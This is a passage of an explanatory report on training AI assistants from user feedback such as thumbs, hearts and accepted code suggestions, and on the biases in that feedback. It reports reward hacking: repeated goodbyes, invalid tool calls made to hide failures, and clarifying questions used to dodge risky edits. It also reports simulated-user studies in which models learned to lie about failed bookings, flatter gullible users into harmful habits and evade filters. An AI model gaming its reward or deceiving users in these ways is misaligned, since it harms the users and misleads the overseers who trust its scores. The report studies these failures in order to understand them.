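Pressing thumbs-down brings no such benefit, which may be why Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found so few in *UXBench*. With a team at the technology company Tencent, they sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and counted 65 thumbs-down. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 outright complaints. A repeated question doesn't always mean the answer was bad, but complaints alone outnumbered the thumbs-down by about three to one. All the users had opted in to sharing their logs, so they may be more willing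 than most to give feedback.

Rates elsewhere are similarly low. About 0.1% of responses at Meta AI receive a reaction, and Morandi and Viswanathan cite feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with some groups of prompts drawing 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others.

### compar:IA

People vote far more on a site built for voting than they do in ordinary assistants. compar:IA is a free French government service where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed its public data up to May 2026 and found that visitors cast a final vote in 36% of conversations and gave a thumbs reaction to at least one answer in 13%. The site names the two models only after the visitor has given feedback, which is an incentive to vote that ordinary assistants lack.

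*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the site's developers, reports more than 300,000 visitors and more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. That is less than one vote per visitor, and the vote count probably includes thumbs reactions, because the public release three months later held 149,209 final votes and 92,841 reactions.

Much less is known about who these visitors are. compar:IA requires no account and collects no demographic information, so nobody can compare its voters with the French public or reweight their votes to match it. Termignon and colleagues believe that visitors are disproportionately people already interested in AI or digital tools. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. A preference in the votes could therefore be specific to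 French teenagers doing an exercise.

Termignon and colleagues also list biases in what visitors ask and how they judge. People avoid confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish them. People who come to test models tend to write shorter, simpler prompts than those with a real task. Some may vote without reading both answers, and long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes for their style.

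Automated traffic could also mislead anyone studying these data. Chen and colleagues removed 119 visitor identifiers that had each started more than 20 conversations in a single day. Together they accounted for nearly 15,000 conversations and almost no votes. Keeping them would have made compar:IA's heaviest users appear the least likely to vote.

### Which responses draw a rating

Whether users rate an answer depends partly on whether they have time. On compar:IA, answers received slightly more thumbs-up when the answer beside them was slow to finish. Chen and colleagues explain that visitors could react to the answer they already had while they waited for the other.

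A money-saving measure on the site allows a rough test of whether satisfied or dissatisfied people react more. From March 2026, when a visitor asked a question that a model had recently answered, the server randomly requested a fresh answer or replayed a stored one. Fresh answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored answers appeared almost at once. Visitors liked the stored answers less, even when the text was identical. Stored answers received 1.36 percentage points fewer thumbs-up and 1.14 points more thumbs-down than fresh answers to the same question, so the total number of reactions hardly changed.

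If the replay only turned some satisfied visitors into dissatisfied ones, satisfied visitors must have been about 1.2 times as likely to react as dissatisfied ones (1.36 divided by 1.14), and the approval rate among reactions would be close to the true one. The margins of error allow a ratio anywhere from about three quarters to two. The questions were also short and often set by a teacher, and people on a comparison site expect to judge answers. Still, the estimate is far from the fivefold difference in the hypothetical example that turned 80% satisfaction into 44% approval. The balance of reactions also varies between products, so a correction that suits one could make another's figures less accurate. Visitors to compar:IA gave a thumbs-up to 6.0% of first answers and a thumbs-down to 2.8%, while dissatisfied responses outnumber satisfied ones in WildFeedback.

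The kind of fault also affects whether people use the thumbs buttons. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which participants imagined various problems with an AI product and looked for a way to report them. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When they thought an answer might be harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. If people respond the same way to real problems, thumbs-down data will contain many unhelpful answers but too few harmful ones.

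In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. They used an automated classifier to flag such conversations in a sample of over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the sample included only rated interactions, it doesn't show how often users rate such conversations. The flagged share grew over the year, and Sharma and colleagues note that a change in who was leaving feedback may be one reason.

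### How votes concentrate in public arenas

The average voter in a public arena casts only a few votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the Chatbot Arena site, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

A small group of very active voters raises that average. In the 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, the most active 1% of voters cast 22%. They averaged roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. Each network address in the log counts as one voter, so a whole school may count as one, and someone who votes at home and at work may count as two.

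When 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, they shift the result by 21% of the gap between their preferences and everyone else's. If 70% of those voters preferred the flattering café answer and 40% of the others did, the votes would overstate support for it by 6.3 percentage points.

Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, studied a similar site for models that turn pictures into three-dimensional objects. Because voters log in, the site counts accounts instead of network addresses. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 and a mean of 15.2, and 3.7% of them cast more than 50. These figures don't establish Ebert's interpretation that participation was broad, without a few "super voters". The 300 or so users with more than 50 votes must have cast at least 12% of the total, and could have cast more than half.

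Counts like these also can't show what share of comparisons each person voted on, because they leave out the comparisons that got no vote. Someone with 60 votes may have voted on every comparison they saw, or on one in twenty during months of heavy use.

### How the heaviest users differ

Heavy users see more responses and so have more chances to vote. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared two groups who used ChatGPT's spoken mode from late 2024. "Power users" had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of spoken messages on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of the mode's users. Automated classifiers searched the transcripts for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name.

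Every cue was more common in the power users' conversations, and some, including pet names, were more than twice as common. But most power users were not emotionally involved either. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, warns that averages across the whole platform may hide a group this small.

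The two groups differed less in how they described themselves. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so and to feel distressed by a change in its voice or personality. Phang and colleagues caution that people chose whether to answer, so the survey may have the same selection problem as votes.

The project also included an experiment in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. By the end, the 10% who spent the most time using ChatGPT were socialising less and had become more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these changes.

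These results make it plausible that counting conversations instead of people favours warmth, because some of the heaviest users treat the assistant as a companion. But the project studied usage and well-being, not votes, and no participant had to choose between a warm answer and a candid one. People who call ChatGPT a friend may still want candid advice, such as a warning that their café will run out of money.

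### The missing link between voting rate and preference

No published study appears to have measured whether people who vote often prefer warmer or more flattering answers than people who vote rarely. The 70% and 40% in the café example are therefore assumptions, and even the direction of the difference is a guess.

The closest evidence is about how strict voters are. Voters on Chatbot Arena can pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers by pressing "both are bad". Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair of models in the same month and found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. The average rejection rate was 17.1%. The study's averages with and without the most active 1% of voters imply that this group rejected both answers about 18.5% of the time, against 16.7% for everyone else. Frequent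 voters therefore judge differently, but removing the top 1% would lower the overall rejection rate by only 0.4 points.

However, strict voters don't necessarily prefer candour. They might reject two answers because neither was flattering enough, and the log contains no text that would show why. The log also counts each person's votes rather than the share of responses they vote on.

To measure the link directly, a developer would need to know how many responses each user saw, how many they voted on, and which kind of answer they prefer. Product logs can supply the first two. To learn preferences without relying on voluntary votes, the developer could select users at random, including people who have never voted, and ask each to choose between a warm and a candid answer to the same request. About 400 replies from frequent voters and 400 from everyone else would estimate each group's preference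 to within 5 percentage points, easily enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the café example. It would be difficult to get nearly everyone to reply, but otherwise the sample would again be self-selected. Zhu and colleagues note that reviews solicited by email can be more representative than spontaneous ones, but that financial or social incentives may introduce their own biases.

compar:IA's public data include the text of the answers, visitor identifiers, and conversations that ended without a vote. Researchers could already use them to check whether visitors who vote in most of their conversations favour warmer answers than visitors who vote in few. This test would be only partial, because the preferences of visitors who never vote would still be unknown. Each visitor's voting rate would also be very rough, because visitors average only about 2.4 conversations each.

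## Production experiments that trained models on user reactions

Some developers have trained a model on user reactions, given it to randomly chosen users, and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. These experiments are the best evidence of what happens to an assistant that learns from votes, which records of who votes can't show. Meta has described two in detail, one for its general assistant and one for its social characters. Makers of coding tools have run similar experiments in which the reaction is whether a programmer accepts suggested code.

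### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their judgements learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users have more varied goals and values, and they are the people the assistant is supposed to satisfy. This is a fair argument for learning from users in general, but the experiment used reactions from only the few users who leave hearts.

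To leave a heart, a Meta AI user has to press and hold on a response and then choose the symbol. Users do this for about one response in a thousand, mostly when they are bonding with the assistant, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were linked to continued use, but the link was modest. A rate of giving hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days after starting. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how many prompts and image requests the user made on the first day.

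The link between hearts and retention is still a correlation across users. Someone who likes the product may both give hearts and come back, without the hearts causing the return. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, they are so rare that the effect would be tiny. The experiment's best result was a 28% increase in hearts, from 0.1% of responses to 0.128%. At the measured odds ratio, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

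A random million responses would contain only about 1,000 hearts, too few to train on comfortably. The team therefore built a million-example training set in which 100,000 responses had a heart. Adding hearted examples raises all the classifier's scores but should leave their order much the same. The added examples don't bring in the opinions of people who never leave hearts. Given one response with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

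Before training an assistant on these scores, they checked whether the scores predicted real behaviour. They scored the answers of ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained to earn hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart rate it had produced in its A/B test. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the low end of the usual margin of error is about 0.8. A developer can apparently use the scores to predict which of two models not trained to earn hearts will collect more of them. The check is weaker evidence about a model trained to raise the score, because training may find responses that raise the classifier's score more than they please people.

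The main experiment compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three trained on a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators, but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
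|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. The aggressive version's loss is modest. Its score is 0.25 below the baseline's, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, if the gap were the same on every prompt.

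The aggressive version received about 280 extra hearts per million responses. A sentiment classifier and the team's own reading both found its answers more positive, with more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they were also most common in the training data. People who used Meta AI for tasks such as spreadsheets probably gave few of the hearts, but the change in tone affected everyone who used this version.

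### Goodbyes that win hearts

In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to have a heart, because people tend to leave hearts as they finish a conversation. Training on this data made the assistant say "bye" nearly four times as often. Both heart-trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the baseline.

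In one of the team's examples, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the assistant gets a high score for replying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish, and the aggressive version says goodbye, then repeats it after each further message. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. Han and colleagues saw the repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, although the word had become almost three times as common in the moderate one.

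Goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would contribute about 2 percentage points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as a hack because some users do want a cheerful assistant, while nobody wants a farewell in reply to a greeting. Hearts don't measure how many users find the cheerfulness tiresome.

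The hack was also surprising because the model trained on hearts kept trying to end conversations, whereas critics of engagement-driven products usually worry that they keep people talking. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them tended to stay. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions, so whether people came back less often is unknown. But the result shows that earning votes and prolonging use are separate goals, and that a model can get better at one by working against the other.

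*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that trained on the opposite signal. The researchers worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In the simplest version of their method, they labeled a response good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there. A reward model trained on these labels then scored several candidate responses, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. In A/B tests, the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

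Chai's rule treats the last response in every conversation as a failure, even if the user left because they had what they needed. A warm farewell that might earn a heart at Meta would therefore count against the model at Chai. Irvine and colleagues started from a model that is small by today's standards, and part of their gain may have come from more coherent replies. Still, the two experiments pushed models in opposite directions on how to end a chat, even though both developers described their signal as a sign of satisfied users.

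### Engagement across Meta's character releases

In the CharacterFlywheel project, Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

Seven of the eight public releases raised both the breadth and the depth of engagement in their A/B tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth for any release was 19.4%. Some of the gains came from new image features rather than from learning what people like. Version 9 introduced images on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 let the characters send pictures unprompted.

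Depth can mislead because it averages only over people who used the product. Suppose 50 people each send a character 40 messages a week and 50 others each send four, for an average of 22. If a new version drives away half of the light users, depth rises 27%, to 28, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall in that case, so it is much safer to use the two measures together. Both rose in Meta's successful releases.

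One test compared two models that differed only in which conversations supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning. The model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic beat the one trained on prompts from earlier versions by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Nie and colleagues explain that training works best on situations close to those the current model produces. Using the latest traffic also means that each version learns mainly from conversations its predecessor attracted, which is one half of the retention loop. The test can't show whether users who disliked the earlier versions had left.

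Over the 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy or lecturing tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The model also got much better at staying in character, but some of its other abilities declined. By version 7 it solved 50.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68% for the Llama model it started from, and its score on one programming test fell from 86% to 66.6%. That version predates the public launch, so public votes can't have caused these losses. They more likely came from specialising in social chat.

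Meta relied mainly on paid annotators for this model, but it asked them to rank responses by how engaging they were, so the model was still trained toward engagement. When a product has this goal, annotators who replace user votes still judge responses by the same criterion.

### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases. Before each release, the team used reward models to estimate how often people would prefer the new version's responses to the old version's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won a record 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, its breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%.

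Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted. Reinforcement learning had pushed it towards unusual responses that the reward model scored highly but had too little training data to score accurately. The model looked worse than its predecessor on the internal prompts, which the training had fitted less closely, though a developer with only the first figure would have expected the best release so far.

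Emoji use also jumped around this time, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data to bring it down. Emojis don't fully explain the failure, though, because their use also jumped in version 11, one of the most successful releases.

User signals had only a supporting role in version 12, and their contribution to its failure is not reported, so the account doesn't establish that training on votes backfires. Nie and colleagues do cite the failure as one reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning afterwards. Version 12 directly shows that a model's scores on predicted preferences can keep rising while its users lose interest.

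### Four biases in models of user signals

The team also trained classifiers to predict thumbs, hearts, written feedback and continued conversation. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and continuation agreed well with the annotator-trained reward model on which versions were better. But the classifiers were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this but no figures, so the reasons are observations by people who worked closely with the data, not measured effects.

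Delayed feedback can skew these ratings. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and press it later, when they get a concrete answer. Suppose the model asks someone planning to open a café about rent, then uses the reply to write a useful plan. The user upvotes the plan but not the question that made it possible. A classifier trained on such data favours long answers over questions.

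People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The vote may reflect their sincere opinion of the whole conversation, but training attaches it to the model's last message, so the classifier learns to associate pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. It also resembles the goodbyes in the heart experiment, which another team ran on a different product.

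The ratio of positive to negative votes also varies between uses. If romantic role-play drew nine thumbs-up for each thumbs-down and image requests drew equal numbers of both, a classifier could predict votes fairly well by recognising romance, without learning anything about quality. This matters less when a developer compares two answers to the same request, since the use is the same for both. But in open-ended chat, a response can steer towards romance, and the classifier might score it higher as a result.

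The last problem is that delight or annoyance from earlier turns can lead a user to approve of an ordinary response or reject a good one. The classifiers relied too heavily on the mood of the preceding messages, which the response being judged can't change.

Earlier turns in a conversation can distort training even without votes. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that emojis could not affect its scores. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chat model imitated the style of the conversation so far. Some habits that seem to come from enthusiastic voters may therefore have come from earlier turns included in the prompts.

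These biases concern when people vote and what a classifier makes of it, so giving each person equal weight would leave them mostly intact.

### What random assignment can't separate

Meta assigned users at random, so the extra hearts in the first study must come from the changed model or from chance, not from the time of year or an influx of new users. The same is true of the gains in engagement. The three versions in the heart experiment also differed only in one reward weight, which makes the experiment unusually good evidence that training on a reaction changes an assistant's behaviour.

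The results don't show whether the 280 extra hearts per million responses came from people who had never left one before or from a small group of enthusiasts who left even more. Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts each user gave, and their statistics treat every prompt as if it came from a different person. This makes the results look more certain than they are. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. If only one in eight of the people who left hearts had left two, the correct interval would include zero. The 28% gain is much more secure and would remain statistically significant even if the variance were nine times as large.

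Neither Meta study isolates the effect of frequent voters. A developer could do so by training one model on all the hearts and another on the same data, weighted so that each user's hearts add up to one, then randomly assigning users to one or the other. Any difference in warmth between the models would show how much frequent voters had changed the first. The baseline in the actual experiment used no hearts, so the result combines the effects of people's real liking for warmth, their habit of voting at the end of a chat, and any ways in which frequent voters differ from other users.

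The character releases are weaker evidence on this question, because several things changed between versions and Nie and colleagues don't report asking users which version they would choose.

### Coding tools trained on accepted suggestions

A code-completion tool shows a suggestion in grey text while a programmer types, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Almost every suggestion therefore gets a response. This largely avoids the problem with hearts, which are hard to interpret because most users don't react at all, though heavy users still supply more of the data.

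Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained directly on these responses in 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

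so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two figures shows that the total number accepted barely moved, rising by about 1% if the opportunities were the same. The main benefit was fewer interruptions.

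A code completion tool can raise its acceptance rate while contributing less code. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of classifier at JetBrains, a maker of programming software, both trained on records of accepted and ignored suggestions. One hid suggestions that programmers seemed likely to reject, and it raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in three programming languages. The tool's share of all code fell by 10% to 14%, but these tests had only about 60 to 150 users in each group and the falls were not statistically significant. The other classifier decided whether to generate a suggestion at all. In a test with about 3,500 users, it raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the tool's share of the code by 2.4%, a statistically significant fall.

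de Moor and colleagues calculated significance by resampling whole users, which avoids the weakness in the heart experiment's statistics. They also ran into a selection problem of their own making. Once a filter hides the suggestions it expects people to reject, nobody can accept them and prove it wrong. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, JetBrains has to switch the old one off, which makes the product worse while it is off.

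Optimising for acceptance also encourages small, safe suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple completions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. This is a better measure because it reflects whether programmers keep a suggestion after they have had time to see if it works. Users can rarely test a flattering answer about a café so quickly.

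User responses can shape a coding tool even when its model isn't trained on them. GitHub trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit using a large language model's grades of its suggestions, and used A/B tests to decide which versions to release. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and rejected all of them. The version that passed in November showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. Cursor got much the same pattern by training directly on acceptance.

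Coding agents, which carry out larger tasks on request, have more ways to exploit a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training Cursor's agent, Composer, on its users' behaviour and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived about 10% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality.

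Composer's training produced two reward hacks. The agent calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because that kept the failure out of the data. In the earlier examples of ratings missing not at random, users chose whether to leave a rating, but here the model's behavior determined whether one existed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

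In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky changes. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question involved no edit that could lose points. The editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed and altered the reward. At Meta, models that predicted thumbs-up instead undervalued clarifying questions, because the classifier treated a response that got no user feedback as a failure. For Composer, such a response was safer than an edit that the user might reject.

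Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulated ones do, since people trying to get work done won't tolerate it for long. Their argument is persuasive for broken tool calls but less so for faults that take weeks to appear, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Programmers may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. The JetBrains paper cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating acceptance as proof of usefulness.

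In customer support, the raters can be professionals. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a pilot in the United States where human support agents compared suggested replies during live conversations, recorded why they used or rejected them, and noted any missing information. Retraining on these records made the replies more helpful, and agents adopted them more often. Agents have a practical reason to care whether a reply is right because they have to send it to a customer, and developers learn more from the recorded reasons than from acceptance alone.

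Even when users respond to nearly every suggestion, they may not be representative of programmers as a whole. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained on accepted suggestions, edits, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out. It excludes business and enterprise plans, so the data omits a large group of professional users.

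## Controlled experiments with simulated users and human participants

Meta's live tests varied the reward used in training, but the company couldn't control who left hearts or why. Researchers can control both by simulating users. If they recruit people instead, they can at least have every participant rate the answers.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on ratings from users simulated by a language model. They built four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

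| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user struggles with something like gambling, drinking or theft and wants approval for it | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Advice on an action | A user wonders whether to do something harmful, such as skip medication, and later reports how it felt | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
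| Booking | The assistant's booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded |
| Political questions | A user's wording reveals their ideology | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to thousands of simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only good and bad examples, not paired comparisons, and used the updated model in the next round.

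Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One trained model told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. Harm also rose in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2. Some habits spread to settings the model had not trained on. A model trained only on advice about actions also learned to lie about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

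The simulated users rewarded these answers because the researchers' prompts described users who would. In the overspending scenarios, for example, the prompt said the user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore tests what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but it can't show how many real people do.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams and colleagues then made these users, whom they call "gameable", a minority in therapy conversations and set all the other users to prefer honest advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those in an assistant's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

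When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one test, the researchers gave it the same message from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, changing only the character traits in the notes. The model offered to help one version of the man find the causes of his anger and told the other to yell more often.

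The average ratings, out of 10, show how the model managed to please both groups:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained when all users were gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained when 2% were gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In the 2% experiment, average satisfaction across all users rises from about 6.74 to 7.13, and gameable users contribute only 0.04 of that 0.39-point gain. A developer tracking this average would see a modest improvement, nearly all of it from people the model treats well.

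Here the model learns to give different answers to different people, even if everyone votes equally often, whereas participation bias gives everyone the same skewed answer. Suppose 2% of café users reveal in their messages that they crave approval, and 95% of them prefer the flattering answer, compared with 40% of the rest. With equal voting, the votes correctly show 41% support for flattery, and a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn to be candid with everyone. But the training formula applies separately to each kind of request. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that starts out flattering half the time and can recognise the 2% will learn to flatter them almost every time and the others less than 2% of the time. Its overall rate of flattery falls from 50% to under 4%, which looks like a success. Giving each user equal weight wouldn't help, because the weights were already equal.

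Whether harmful encouragement raises the model's average score depends heavily on how easily the model can recognise the gameable minority. In the table, such encouragement gains about 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses about 5.4 with anyone else, so it produces a net gain on average only when the user is at least 55% likely to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability to that level. Notes that describe someone as gullible can be a strong enough cue, but a single message about a café probably isn't. An assistant that remembers months of conversations might have enough evidence.

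In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, which let the model learn to target them from much weaker cues. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm in people who liked red but not in those who liked blue. It learned this faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In two harder versions there were no notes, and the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely on how users replied. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. In that 20%, the model misjudged users who wanted honest advice and encouraged them instead.

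Paid annotators are harder to target in this way than users are, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, while a user's conversation reveals a lot about the user.

### What safety data and filters fixed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing public safety datasets into every round of training, did little to reduce harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

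Training in therapy talk with safety data did improve the model's scores on standard tests. On a test of whether it changes factual answers to suit the user, the model scored 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the original model (lower is better). On a toxicity test, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 12% to 4%. A developer who relied on these tests would conclude that the model had become safer. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on both tests, since the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger its harmful answers.

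The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter the training data by removing conversations it judged harmful. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

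The filter failed in two ways. In therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful examples and left mainly borderline ones, but the model still produced plainly harmful answers. The model apparently learned from the borderline examples that more agreement earns a higher rating, and became more agreeable than in any example it had trained on. In the booking setting, the filter could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then began to discourage users from booking at all. After the tool failed to find tickets for *Swan Lake*, the model told a user that the ballet's slow pace might not be for everyone. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that hiding an error was deceptive.

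Using a language model to judge outputs worked better for detecting overt harm than for preventing it. But finding targeted behaviour requires judging replies to the kinds of users the assistant trained on, and usually only the developer has those conversations.

### Whether people prefer agreement

The simulations assume that some users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a single reply that either defended them or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat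 the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an agreeing reply than after a disagreeing one, on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
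| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave better ratings to the agreeing chatbot, which left them less willing to apologise, than to the disagreeing one. They called both objective or fair about equally often, so many of them probably took the agreeing chatbot's support for an impartial verdict.

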